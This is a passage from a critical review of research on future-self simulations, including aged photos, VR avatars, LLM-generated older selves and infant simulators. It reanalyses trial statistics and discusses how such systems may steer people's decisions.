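Many of these participants came from a comparatively well-off group. *Connecting to Your Future Self* gives this as a reason to try aged avatars at an American community college, where students' incomes vary more. In *The future is now*, Sims, Raposo and colleagues (2020) took 106 students from a compulsory course about moving to college and randomly assigned them to see avatars of themselves at their current age or older. Those who saw the older avatar gave more correct answers on a test of financial knowledge and said "don't know" less often. They were also more interested in workshops on investing and retirement.

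Seeing an older avatar can't have taught the students any finance. Sims and colleagues found that confidence explained the higher scores, not the reverse. The students may have tried harder to recall what they knew, or may have guessed more often and sometimes been right. Either would be a modest change, but it could still matter, because someone who expects not to understand pensions may never look into them. The older avatar made no difference to planning for nearer matters, such as student aid and credit cards. That fits the idea that an aged face affects only choices that matter to the older self, but it conflicts with the short-delay result from the 21 people in the virtual mirror study.

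The effect of aged photos may depend on the viewer's age. In *Strengthening Retirement Planning*, Yeung, Lin and Ho (2024) randomly assigned 401 workers in Hong Kong, with an average age of 42, to see either a current or an aged photo of themselves, and either to write down plans for five days or not. The aged photos produced more negative emotions. Two weeks later, among those who had seen an aged photo and written down plans, older workers reported more retirement planning than younger ones. This age difference had faded by six months.

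In *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, Yeung and Chung (2025) describe a related experiment with 203 workers. People who saw their aged face felt more negative about their future selves. Those feelings were associated with less closeness to the future self over the next five days, and with fewer retirement planning activities six months later. The estimated effect along this path was small, at −0.02 in each of four areas of planning, and aged photos could still encourage planning in other ways. The links from feelings to closeness and planning are also correlational, because the researchers did not randomise how people felt.

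Designers shouldn't assume that a 42-year-old will react to her aged face as calmly as the students in the Hershfield laboratory did, because it may remind her that she is already ageing. Yeung and Chung recommend presenting a positive image of ageing. A system could also ask people how they feel about the picture before it asks them to do anything.

### Whether embodiment adds anything

Virtual reality costs far more than a photo in equipment and staff time. Researchers hoped it would change behaviour more, because people wouldn't have to rely on their own imagination.

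The offenders' study provides only weak support. Before the session, 24 men reported which of nine things they had done in the past seven days, including drinking, overspending, missing work and stealing. A week after the session, 21 of them reported again. The average fell from 3.3 behaviours to 2.8 (one-tailed p = 0.07). The researchers call this a non-significant trend, but the paper's title states that the interaction "reduces self-defeating behavior".

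The study had no randomised control group. To check whether behaviour would have changed anyway, van Gelder and colleagues later questioned 23 other offenders twice, a week apart, without any virtual reality. Their average hardly changed, from 2.26 to 2.13. But these men weren't randomly assigned to their group, and they had less room to improve because they started with fewer of the behaviours. The comparison therefore can't show that the session caused the fall in the first group.

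After the session, the men found their future selves easier to picture, and those whose picture became clearer tended to report a larger fall in self-defeating behaviour. But they felt no more connected to their future selves, and a week later they saw fewer opportunities ahead than right after the session (4.9 against 5.3 out of 7). The researchers suggest that the exercise may have made the men aware of how far their past choices had limited them, and that this could be a necessary step towards change. That awareness could also discourage people, so a system for those with few prospects should check for discouragement.

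*Feeling connected but dissimilar to one’s future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* tests embodiment more directly. Ninety male students each chose something they would like to have achieved in ten years, then interviewed the version of themselves who had achieved it. They asked ten questions from one chair and answered them from another. One group used two real chairs and their imagination. A second group used virtual reality with an empty second chair, and a third used virtual reality with an aged avatar to inhabit. Each student then picked a behaviour to start within a week to help him become that person.

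A week later, 78% of those who had used real chairs said they had started and meant to continue, compared with 76% of those with the aged avatar and 68% of those in virtual reality without one. Chance could easily produce differences this small in groups of about 30, so a moderate benefit from embodiment remains possible. Still, the avatar group did no better than the chair group, and the avatar didn't help students who were poor at forming mental images, whom it should have helped most.

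The researchers note that in earlier studies only about half of people followed through on health intentions. That comparison makes the exercise look more effective than it was, because these students had chosen something they could do within days, and every group had done some version of the interview. Fifteen of the 66 students who reported success misremembered which behaviour they had picked, although they always named one of the alternatives they had written down.

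Raad and colleagues also found that, among 659 festival visitors, changes in health beliefs and intentions did not differ significantly between people who saw an aged face, danced in the ageing suit or estimated their life expectancy. Among those who used the face filter, intentions to live healthily rose by only 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, which could be due to chance.

### Three weeks with an older self

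The FutureU trial was larger and longer than the offenders' study and the chair experiment, and it had an active control. With a researcher's help, all 321 first-year students, 89% of them women, set one goal for the year, one for the month and one for the coming week. A third then received only reminders to set new weekly goals and fill in questionnaires. Another third used the app for about five minutes a day over three weeks. They chatted with a program that set them exercises, and about every other day they touched a virtual finger on the screen to meet their older self. The rest had three half-hour virtual reality sessions, a week apart, in which they switched between their present and older bodies. Both the app and the virtual reality sessions also taught students to plan for obstacles, with plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y".

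Both versions raised all three parts of future self-continuity more than goal-setting alone did. Vividness rose by 0.49 standard deviations with the app and 0.35 in virtual reality. Connectedness and positive feeling rose by about 0.44 with both versions. As in the festival study, the more immersive format had no detectable advantage on these measures.

Only the virtual reality group improved more than the control group on weekly goals, and the effect was large (d = 0.88). However, students reported their own progress by rating their agreement with three statements: that they had often thought about their goal, had worked hard towards it, and had achieved it. Only the last statement is about achievement, and nobody checked whether it was true.

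In the virtual reality group, a researcher also helped each student set that week's goal at the start of the session and checked that it was specific, measurable and attainable. Students in the other two groups set their goals alone. Guided students may have chosen goals that were easier to reach or to recognise as reached, and may have worked harder because they would soon meet the researcher again.

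Other results from the trial make this explanation more plausible. The app raised future self-continuity about as much as virtual reality did, yet had no effect on weekly goals (d = −0.08), so a closer bond with the older self can't be the main reason the virtual reality group did better on them. The remaining candidates are the immersion and the researcher's help. The weekly goals were meant as steps towards the monthly one, but the virtual reality group did no better than the others on monthly goals. Help with choosing manageable weekly goals would produce this pattern. The paper acknowledges that the trial can't separate the two, and treats the result as a hypothesis for further research. A fair test would give every group the same help, or run the virtual reality sessions without a researcher.

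Neither version reduced impulsivity or self-defeating behaviour such as missing classes, and neither raised self-efficacy or commitment to the yearly goal. Grades didn't differ either, and they were the only one of these outcomes taken from university records rather than students' own reports. Psychology and education students may already think about the future more than most people, which would leave less to improve. But these students' future self-continuity did rise, without the expected change in behaviour.

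The gains had also largely faded six months later, except for the more positive feeling about the future. Relative to the control group, vividness with the app had initially risen by 0.49 standard deviations but then fell by 0.36, a decline the researchers describe as slight. Subtracting the declines from the original gains in vividness and connectedness for both versions leaves gains of between 0.07 and 0.13.

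The researchers suggest booster sessions, which an app could provide cheaply, but students might not use them. The share of the app group who opened it every day fell from 41% in the first week to 17% by the third, although they were earning money or course credit for completing the study's questionnaires.

### A field trial with real pensions

Goldstein and Hershfield, who had worked on the 2011 savings experiments, later helped to test aged images of people's own faces on people saving their own money (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023, *Saving for retirement*). The team worked with a pension provider in Mexico, where employers' compulsory contributions leave many workers with less than 30% of their former salary in old age. In July 2018 they randomly assigned all 48,853 of the provider's clients who used a government savings app to two groups. During August, half received eight messages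 inviting them to see their future selves, such as "Do you want to see how you will look in old age?" The other half received reminders to save, at the same times and through the same channels.

Clients who followed the link could take a selfie and, within seconds, see themselves about 20 years older. A caption asked how much they wanted to save so that this older person could live well, and a button led to the savings page. Of the 24,427 clients invited, 45% opened the linked page, 28% took a selfie and 10.5% went on to the savings page.

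Of these clients, 412 (1.7%) made a one-time contribution, compared with 355 (1.5%) of those who got ordinary reminders. The difference was statistically significant, and Robalino and colleagues describe it as a 16% increase. However, they added one-time contributions as a separate outcome after preregistering the others, which they openly report. The preregistered outcomes, which they had publicly committed to before the trial began, were whether clients signed up for recurring deposits, whether they made any voluntary contribution, and how much they contributed.

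The invitation improved neither preregistered measure of participation. In the control group, 14.9% of people made at least one voluntary contribution and 13.7% used recurring deposits, according to the supplement by Robalino and colleagues. The invitation changed these shares by an estimated −0.1 and −0.4 percentage points. Both changes could be due to chance, although even a sample this large could miss a small effect. Most voluntary savers used recurring deposits, so the apparent benefit appeared only in the less common way of saving. The researchers advise caution because they tested many outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely.

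They also calculate that offering the filter to all 2.2 million users of the app would bring in about 470 pesos of savings for every peso spent. This estimate depends on an average increase in one-time contributions of 24 pesos per client. The standard error reported in the supplement is 18 pesos, so the plausible range runs from a decrease of about 11 pesos to an increase of about 60. Even a tiny effect would repay the filter's cost, but the trial doesn't establish that there is one.

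On a rough comparison, the effect was much smaller in the field trial than in the laboratory. The trial's standard error implies that one-time contributions had a standard deviation of about 2,000 pesos, so the effect size was about 0.01, compared with 0.52 to 0.77 in the three Hershfield experiments that reported one. A few very large deposits inflate the standard deviation, so this comparison somewhat understates the trial's effect. But even if the whole increase came from the 28% who took a selfie, the effect size for them would be only about 0.04.

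Some of this drop comes from how the trial was run. Everyone in the laboratory saw a face, and the control group in Mexico had a link straight to the savings page while the others had to go through an external website first. Giving up real pesos is also harder than moving a slider, particularly for people with little to spare. The laboratory figures were probably too high as well, because in groups of about 20, only a large difference can reach statistical significance. The trial can't show whether the aged face mattered to the people who contributed more, since an unusual message may have been enough to make them think about saving.

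For the student who wants to save, the best-supported version of this technique is also the cheapest. It puts a neutral picture of her older face on the page where she sets her pension contribution, which might raise the amount she chooses that day. Neither the picture nor a virtual body has yet been shown to keep people doing something every week for years, such as exercising or studying. A designer who proposes a headset should first show that it works better than the two-chair exercise.

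## Building a conversation with an AI-generated future self

Unlike an aged photo, a simulated older self can answer the student in as much detail as she likes when she asks whether teaching was worth it. A language model makes up the answer under a designer's instructions, so the designer has to decide how her life went as well as how she looks.

### From questionnaire to conversation

Users first fill in a life-story questionnaire about their past and their hopes. In *Future You* (2024), each question came with a sample answer in grey. The designer's choice of topics and sample answers already suggests what a good life contains. No question covered how likely the user's hopes were to come true, or what the user would do if one of them failed.

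A chatbot can collect the same material. In *Possible You* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues built one that asked for a specific moment whenever someone gave a vague answer, such as "I enjoy helping others."

The 2024 system next invented the user's future memories. It put her answers into a template that described her at 60 as "successful" in her chosen career and able to "give definitive advice and life lessons". It then sent follow-up questions on each topic to GPT-3.5, a now long-outdated model, and joined the replies into a backstory. For the student who hopes to teach biology, the model made up the struggling pupil and the trip to the nature preserve. These details make the older self believable, but the student can't learn from them how often struggling pupils recover.

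Poonsiriwong and colleagues used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their life-choice experiment. They wanted every older self to have achievements, pleasant everyday feelings and a sense that the work had been meaningful. One might mention tenure and savings, then morning coffee on the porch with a partner. The older self also recalled wondering, at the user's age, whether this was the right choice, which puts the doubt in the past and implies that the choice was right.

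After one program adds wrinkles and grey hair to the user's photo, another can animate it so that the lips move with the speech. The designer also picks the backdrop, such as a clinic if the future self is a doctor. Voice cloning copies the timbre, rhythm and pitch of the user's voice and requires her specific consent.

Finally, the designer scripts how the conversation opens. In the 2024 system, the older self introduced itself, explained how the user's dream had turned out and told its happiest family stories. The script also had it mention "casually and briefly" that the future might be different. After that, the user could ask anything, and the model improvised when the memories didn't cover a question.

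### Making every path turn out well

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had the model portray the best realistic version of each path. According to Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* (2026), they showed only positive outcomes because imagining negative futures can increase distress. UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self* adds that they kept the older selves from making suggestions so that people could use them as a sounding board. But an older self can still persuade someone to choose medicine without recommending it, by describing thirty contented years as a doctor.

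The instruction also hides risk. One of the decisions that participants brought was whether to go to medical school or become a full-time currency trader. Suppose that a good outcome on either path is worth 10 to this person and a bad one is worth 2, and that medicine works out 80% of the time and trading 10%. These numbers are only for illustration. The expected values are then:

Medicine: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4

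Trading: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

If he meets two older selves who both succeeded, he sees a 10 for each path. This hides the main reason to prefer medicine, even though the designer treated both paths alike.

A one-sided simulation portrays only one of the options a person is weighing, while a balanced simulation portrays each of them with equal care. Giving each option an equally happy ending is a poor way to achieve balance, because it leaves out how often each one works out and what life is like when it doesn't.

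Some systems are more realistic. Pataranutaporn and colleagues combined users' answers with US labour statistics and had each older self describe the hardest part of the job, but their sample astronaut talks about weightlessness and isolation, which she overcame, and never about the odds of getting the job. A three-year horizon, as in *Letters from Future Self* (Jeon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), may make realism easier. In one letter written by a model, a participant's future self, by then a busy young reporter, admitted that the excitement fades and that she might question her choice of career. Another participant, who wrote the reply himself, imagined that work hadn't gone as smoothly as planned and that he was still single. These are single examples, but they show that a future self can be believable without having got everything it wanted.

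A hopeful ending is easier to defend when the user isn't choosing between options. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) describes a chatbot concept that speaks from a near future in which the user's current problem has worked out. The chatbot is meant to comfort someone who fears the worst. The risk is false reassurance rather than pushing someone into a career.

The philosopher Ruth Chang is developing a chatbot for hard decisions that takes a different approach. Science News reports that its exercises take hours and include working through how each option might turn out well or badly. Chang argues that in a hard choice no option is objectively better, so more information about the future can't settle it. She thinks people have to decide what kind of person they are ready to commit to being, and that sometimes the rational course is to wait. A simulated older self can't easily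 portray waiting, because it has already lived one of the paths.

### The first trial

The 2024 researchers tested their typed version on people aged 18 to 30. They recruited 400 and analysed 344. Of these, 73 filled in the questionnaire and chatted with their older self for 10 to 30 minutes, 76 only filled in the questionnaire, 103 chatted with a generic assistant, and 92 did neither. Everyone answered the same seven-point scales before and after. The average changes were:

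| Measure | Older self | Questionnaire only | Generic chatbot | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | −0.68 | −0.04 | −0.12 | +0.21 |
| Feeling unmotivated | −0.77 | −0.14 | −0.58 | +0.15 |
| Future self-continuity | +0.42 | +0.22 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Agency | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.20 | −0.12 |
| Optimism | +0.24 | +0.14 | +0.26 | +0.09 |
| Considering future consequences | −0.01 | +0.19 | +0.09 | +0.04 |

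Future self-continuity rose significantly more among people who talked to their older self than in any other group, but the questionnaire alone produced about half the gain. The conversation mainly added a feeling of similarity to the older self (+0.58, against +0.13 for the questionnaire). The designers had tried to create this feeling by having the older self use phrases such as "when I was your age" and point out goals it shared with the user. People may have reported feeling similar partly because the older self kept telling them they were.

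Anxiety fell more in people who talked to their AI-generated future self than in people who filled in the questionnaire or did neither. The difference from the generic chatbot narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), and the generic chatbot also made people feel less unmotivated. Some of the relief may therefore come from talking to any friendly chatbot.

Measures closer to action changed little. Optimism, self-esteem, self-reflection and attention to future consequences showed no significant effect. Agency differed significantly only between the group that used the generic chatbot and the group that did neither. The researchers acknowledged that envisioning the future may not be enough to make people pursue their goals.

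The group sizes are also a concern. If the researchers divided the 400 roughly equally, they lost about a quarter of the older-self group and almost nobody from the generic-chatbot group. They excluded people who failed attention checks or had technical problems, so those who completed the most demanding condition may have been unusually keen. The degrees of freedom reported for the anxiety test, 3 and 376, also imply 380 people in four groups, but the sample was 344.

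### Text, voice or video

Albrecht and colleagues compared typed chat, a cloned voice with a still portrait, and a talking avatar. They randomly assigned 23 people to each format and another 23 to a control group that used a generic assistant with a neutral voice and face. After adjustment for starting scores, future self-continuity was higher in all three groups than in the control group, by 0.60 points with typed chat, 0.74 with the avatar and 0.76 with the voice.

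The formats did not differ significantly from one another, but with groups of this size, a comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Participants also complained of lag and poor lip-syncing, which newer software might fix. Until someone shows that an avatar works better, text is the sensible default, because it costs less and doesn't require a voice recording.

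The adjusted comparisons with the control group showed no significant differences in mood, motivation or hope, although the abstract states that all three formats also improved emotional well-being and motivation relative to that group. Hope rose by about a third of a point within each format, but that figure doesn't compare the formats with the control group. The fall in anxiety seen in the 2024 trial therefore didn't recur against a talking control, although this sample was much smaller.

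Ratings of persuasiveness correlated moderately with gains in future self-continuity, at 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation in the gains. Pataranutaporn and colleagues similarly found that people who considered the portrayal more realistic ended with higher future self-continuity and career commitment, though the researchers note that people who already felt connected to their futures may have found the portrayal more real. If persuasiveness does cause the gains, a team that adjusts its system to raise future self-continuity will probably also make it more persuasive, including about things the user never asked for help with.

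Format did affect what people talked about. In typed chats, 52.6% of messages were about careers and business, and 18.7% were reflections on life and the future. Reflections made up 26.0% of messages with voice and 31.1% with the avatar. This may be another reason for designers to choose text if they want users to plan their training.

Albrecht and colleagues also claim that the choice of language model matters more than the format, because Claude 4 scored 40.8% higher than ChatGPT-3.5. But that comparison used five simulated users, and another language model scored the conversations, so it gives designers little evidence of how people would respond.

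### One older self or several

Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran the main test of what happens when a designer portrays one option, both, or one the user never mentioned. Each of 192 young Americans described a decision between two options, A and B. Of these decisions, 37% were about education, 26% about careers and 17% about moving house or country. Before the experiment, 107 people preferred A, 77 preferred B and 8 preferred something else.

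The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. In two groups, people talked to one older self, who had taken either option A (38 people) or option B (39). A balanced group of 38 met both, in whichever order they liked. Another 40 met both and also an older self who had taken an option C that the system had invented. For example, someone torn between medicine and engineering who had mentioned a passion for teaching might meet a professor of bioengineering. The conversations took about seven to ten minutes in total.

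The 37 people in the control group thought about their decision as they normally would and clicked a button when they were ready. The abstract calls this "guided imagination", but the procedure gave them little guidance and set no minimum time. A group that spent ten minutes on a proper imagination exercise, or talked to a friend, would have been a stronger comparison. The decision scientist Simon van Baal told Science News that he would have liked a control group that talked to a living person.

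Of the people who met only the older self from option A, 18.4% switched to A, compared with 8.1% of the control group. Of those who met only the older self from option B, 15.4% switched to B, compared with 5.3% of the control group. In the balanced group, 34.2% changed their choice in either direction, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Of those who met the older self from option C, 20.0% switched to C, while 2.7% of the control group chose a new option.

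The conversations had no such advantage on the psychological measures. Future self-continuity rose by 0.36 points both in the control group and among people who met the older self from option A. It rose by 0.51 in the balanced group, but the differences between groups were not significant. Changes in agency and decisional conflict (how torn and uncertain people felt) also did not differ significantly between groups, although people who met the older self from option B became less conflicted and more confident in their agency.

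### Rechecking the p-values

The researchers compared these shares with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The percentages imply that 13 of the 38 people in the balanced group changed their choice, and 4 of the 37 in the control group, which makes 17 of 75. If the simulation had no effect, the probability that exactly x of those 17 would be in the balanced group is

P(x) = C(38, x) × C(37, 17 − x) / C(75, 17)

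where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding P(13) to P(17) gives 0.015, which is the published p-value. But this value is one-tailed, although the description of the analysis doesn't mention that. A two-tailed test gives 0.026.

The last two columns below are fresh calculations from the published percentages and group sizes, and don't come from the researchers.

| Comparison with control | Counts | Published p | One-tailed p | Two-tailed p |
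|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to A after A's older self | 7/38 v 3/37 | 0.068 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Shift to B after B's older self | 6/39 v 2/37 | 0.054 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Any shift after both | 13/38 v 4/37 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Choosing the invented option C | 8/40 v 1/37 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

The p-values for the balanced group and for option C stay below 0.05 on a two-tailed test, although neither result would be significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

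The results for a single older self are much weaker. Both published p-values miss the 0.05 threshold. The researchers label them marginal, but they also call the influence significant in the results section and present it as an established finding in the abstract. UCLA Anderson Review repeats that people were roughly twice as likely to shift, without mentioning that chance could explain it. The recalculated p-values are even higher. The researchers may have used different counts, for example by leaving out people who already preferred the option, but they don't say so. Their control figure for option B is 5.3% in one comparison and 2.7% in another, and no whole number of people out of 37 gives 5.3%. If the control count were one person instead of two, the one-tailed p-value for option B would be 0.06.

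The steering effect is the extra share of people who move towards an option because the system portrayed it. For option A, it was 10.3 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −5 to 25 points, so the true effect could be zero or very large. The denominator includes people who already preferred A and so couldn't shift to it. If 44% of the people in the denominator started out preferring something else, as in the whole sample, about 17 could have shifted, and 7 did.

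The published figures imply that 8 of the 38 people in the balanced group, or 21%, shifted to A, slightly more than after meeting A's older self alone. To show that a one-sided simulation pushes people in one direction, the researchers would also need to report how many people who met only A's older self moved away from A.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran a regression in which all four kinds of conversation were associated with more changes of mind, with p-values from 0.013 to 0.052. This doesn't strengthen the single-option results, because the regression predicted any change of choice, regardless of direction, and adjusted for answers people gave after the conversation, which the conversation may have affected.

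The doubling is not an established fact, but designers should still assume that one-sided simulations can steer people, because a weak test that finds no clear effect is poor evidence of safety.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues take the balanced group's 34.2% as a sign that people engaged more deeply with their decisions, but it could also mean that many of them were easily swayed by whichever older self they found more charming. People who changed their choice ended with weaker intentions to follow through than people who didn't. This could be because they had just discovered a better option, as the researchers suggest, but it could equally be because they had become less sure of both.

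Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether the number of futures matters by randomly assigning 209 people aged 18 to 24 to read about one career, read about six, or browse a government careers website. Those who read about careers got either stories told by their own future selves or impersonal descriptions. Reading about six careers raised future self-continuity more than the website did (p = 0.025), but reading about one did not (p = 0.28). Commitment to a career leaned the other way, though neither difference was significant. The researchers suggest that several futures may help people explore and that a single one may help them commit. However, the six-career result combined people who met their future selves with people who read impersonal descriptions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of meeting several future selves.

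### An option the system invented

The invented option, option C, produced the largest relative difference in the life-choice experiment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that it expanded people's choices. The system based it on the interests each person had described and offered it alongside both original options, which people could still choose. For example, someone who loves both science and teaching may never have considered becoming a professor of bioengineering. A good careers adviser would suggest it, and few people would call that manipulation.

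On the other reading, the system steered people towards an option it had chosen for them. Van Baal points out that companies can lure customers to inferior products because they are shiny and new. Option C had that advantage, and a successful older self vouched for it. The user had had years to notice the drawbacks of medicine and engineering, but only a few minutes to think of any for the third career. In a commercial product, the operator could choose the third option. Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine a careers app that favours the paths of its partner employers.

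The experiment can't distinguish between these readings, because the control group never heard of a specific third option. Science News reports that the researchers only asked them whether they would choose a path they hadn't considered before. The gap between 20.0% and 2.7% therefore combines the effect of a new idea with the effect of meeting someone who had lived it. A better comparison would give another group the same suggestion in one written sentence. If just as many people took it up, the older self would be unnecessary. Giving some people an older self from a randomly chosen career would test the opposite possibility, that a happy enough ending can persuade people to choose almost anything.

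Even a well-meant third option can narrow someone's choices. In preliminary work that Adrian Camilleri described to Science News, a chatbot advised hypothetical people with higher incomes to dream big and think long-term, and those with lower incomes to take fewer risks and seek stability. A system that did this would generate different futures for two students with the same interests but different incomes, and neither student would see the other's.

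### What people did afterwards

None of these conversational experiments recorded what people did afterwards. The life-choice study measured preferences and intentions within the same session, and Pat Pataranutaporn told Science News that it remains to be seen whether people stick with their choices.

A related experiment did record a real choice, although its participants read letters and couldn't reply. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, 1,654 American parents learned about both a good and a bad climate future for 2050, then chose whether to keep a $0.50 bonus or give it to a tree-planting charity. The letters increased parents' empathy for future generations. But compared with a factual report, the share who donated was only 3 percentage points higher after a letter from a stranger and 4 points higher after one from their own future child. Chance could explain both differences,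 though the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 10 points. Support for climate policy didn't change detectably either.

The analysis included only parents who had opened both scenarios, and fewer did so in the letter groups (515 and 480) than in the report group (659). The parents who remained in the letter groups may have been more interested in the subject, which would tend to exaggerate the letters' effect. Even with that possible advantage, a more emotional message didn't clearly lead more parents to give up fifty cents.

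A trial of future-self conversations could use an equally simple measure. If the student ends her chat determined to become a teacher, the researchers could check six months later whether she has applied for a training course.

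## Showing consequences and successful performance

Few researchers have checked what people did years after a vivid simulation. A team in Perth, Western Australia, did so with a simulated baby that schools used to discourage teenage pregnancy, and found more pregnancies among girls who had looked after one than among girls who had not.

### The simulated baby

An infant simulator is a doll that copies the sleeping and feeding patterns of a real baby. Barclay (2016) explains in *Use of infant simulators does not reduce teenage pregnancies* that the doll is meant to make girls take more care not to conceive by showing them how much a baby intrudes on their social life and freedom. According to Scimex's *Robot babies increase pregnancy rates in teens*, similar programmes run in 89 countries, although nobody had tested one in a randomised trial before.

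Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues, in *Efficacy of infant simulator programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy*, enrolled 57 of the 66 eligible schools and randomly assigned 28 to the Virtual Infant Parenting programme and 29 to the standard health curriculum. Between 2003 and 2006, 1,267 girls aged 13 to 15 took the programme, in which each cared for a doll for 64 hours, and 1,567 girls had the standard lessons. The researchers followed all 2,834 girls to age 20 through hospital and abortion clinic records, so the results didn't depend on the girls' memory or candour.

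By then, 97 girls from the programme (8%) had given birth at least once, compared with 67 in the control group (4%). The first recorded pregnancy ended in abortion for 113 girls from the programme (9%) and 101 in the control group (6%). After adjustment for other differences between the groups, girls from the programme were 36% more likely to become pregnant than those in the control group (relative risk 1.36, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.67).

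Barclay repeats two explanations that Brinkman and colleagues quote from earlier studies. Some girls may have decided that a real baby would be easier than the doll, and others may have enjoyed the attention they got while carrying it around. Both explanations are speculative, but a simulation could plausibly fail in either way. A girl might have a vivid experience but blame the doll for the unpleasant parts, or she might get a reward that the designers never planned. A designer could catch either problem early by asking a few users what they had concluded from the experience.

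*Study protocol for the evaluation of an Infant Simulator based program* describes the doll as one part of a larger programme, so the trial's results can't show what the doll did on its own. Also, about 45 girls took part per programme school, compared with about 54 per control school, and girls who agree to take a doll home may differ from girls who agree only to ordinary lessons. Adding the births and abortions gives pregnancy rates of roughly 17% in the programme group and 11% in the control group, a ratio of about 1.5, although some girls may count twice. The adjusted ratio is lower, which suggests that the programme group was at somewhat higher risk from the start, and the adjustment may have missed part of the difference.

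The evidence that the programme increased pregnancies is therefore weaker than the evidence that it failed to reduce them. If the programme had in fact achieved a worthwhile reduction, the remaining differences between the groups would have to be large enough to make that reduction look like a 36% increase.

### From fear to action or avoidance

Many simulations of consequences are fear appeals, which try to change behaviour by showing people the harm they will suffer if they don't act. The most influential account of how these work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992.

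Suppose a smoker sees a simulation of his own face after 30 more years of smoking. According to the model, he first judges the threat, meaning how serious the damage is and how likely it is to happen to him. If he thinks it's trivial or unlikely, he ignores it. If it frightens him, he then judges efficacy, both whether quitting would prevent the damage (response efficacy) and whether he could quit (self-efficacy).

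If he believes both, he deals with the danger, perhaps by booking an appointment at a clinic. If he doubts either, he is still frightened, but he can relieve the fear without addressing the danger, perhaps by closing the app or deciding that the software exaggerates. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* calls these two responses danger control and fear control. The same picture can lead to either, so on this theory a designer needs to know what the smoker believes about quitting before showing him anything frightening.

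Researchers disagree about how much efficacy matters. Peters, Ruiter and Kok concluded in 2013 that threats changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) reports the 2013 effect under high efficacy as d = 0.31, from six studies. The average effect of fear appeals on behaviour was only 0.11 and could have been due to chance.

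Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They pooled 127 papers with 27,372 participants and found that fear appeals generally worked, with an average effect of 0.29. Messages with a statement about efficacy had a larger effect (0.43), but those without one still had a positive effect (0.21). Health bodies also disagree. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

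The two analyses differ partly because they measured different things. Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour and included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy, so they had very few. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score for each sample, and attitudes are easier to change than habits.

They also recorded what each message said, but the theory is about what the audience believes. A tetanus leaflet that never says the vaccine works well can still persuade readers who already know that it does. So an average effect of 0.21 for messages without efficacy statements doesn't show that frightening messages work on people who feel helpless.

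Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of fear appeal that backfired on average, but individual appeals can still backfire. In the 21 samples that compared high with moderate fear, the effect of the extra fear ranged from −2.58 to 1.06. The simulated baby is also a different kind of intervention from a leaflet or a film, and its results came out a year after their review.

If Peters and colleagues are right, a designer should show damage only to users who believe they can prevent it, whereas Tannenbaum and colleagues' view implies that showing it to everyone is usually safe but often of little benefit. Asking users about their beliefs takes a minute, so the cautious policy has little downside under either view.

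### What makes a frightening simulation work better

Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared different kinds of fear appeal. The comparisons most relevant to simulations are below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Average effect of the first | Average effect of the second |
|---|---|---|
| One-time v repeated behaviour | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 0.21 (0.14 to 0.29) |
| Harm is serious and likely v serious only | 0.39 (0.28 to 0.50) | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) |
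| Text v pictures or video | 0.36 (0.25 to 0.47) | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) |
| University students v general population | 0.34 (0.24 to 0.43) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.29) |

The intervals overlap in every row except the first, so the other differences are less certain. They also come from comparing separate studies, which may have differed in other ways. Still, pictures and videos did no better than text, and possibly worse, which is an awkward result for designers of vivid simulations.

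More frightening content didn't help either. High levels of depicted fear had almost the same effect as moderate levels (a difference of −0.05), although the interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24. Driving campaigns show that messages can frighten people but may do little to change their behaviour. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found that threatening messages strongly increased fear (r = 0.64). But for fear appeals about driving safety, Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.11 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with an interval that includes zero. A designer who tests a simulation by asking whether it frightened people could easily conclude that it works when it doesn't.

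The second row gives the best argument for using a person's own face. A photograph of someone else's diseased lungs shows a smoker that the harm is serious, but he can still think it won't happen to him. A simulated image of his own face, damaged by smoking, makes that harder to believe.

Bigsby and Albarracín analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals had about twice the effect on intentions and behaviour when they included a statement that the recommended action works (0.35, compared with 0.18 without one). Including a statement that people are able to take that action made no difference (0.29 with one, 0.31 without).

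Confidence may still matter. The researchers found only one suitable experiment that varied the two kinds of statement independently, and a sentence such as "It'll be easy, don't worry" may not make anyone more confident. A simulation could instead show the user succeeding, which is the idea behind self-modelling.

Response efficacy is a particular problem for shared dangers such as climate change, because one household can't prevent a flood by giving up its car. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, fear appeals about the environment had an effect of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect, 0.24, for a category that also included other social issues. Neither analysis separates behaviour from intentions for this topic. In the trial of AI-written climate letters, which did measure behaviour, the letters didn't clearly lead more parents to donate.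 Until a trial finds otherwise, designers should assume that a simulated disaster may move people emotionally without changing their behaviour.

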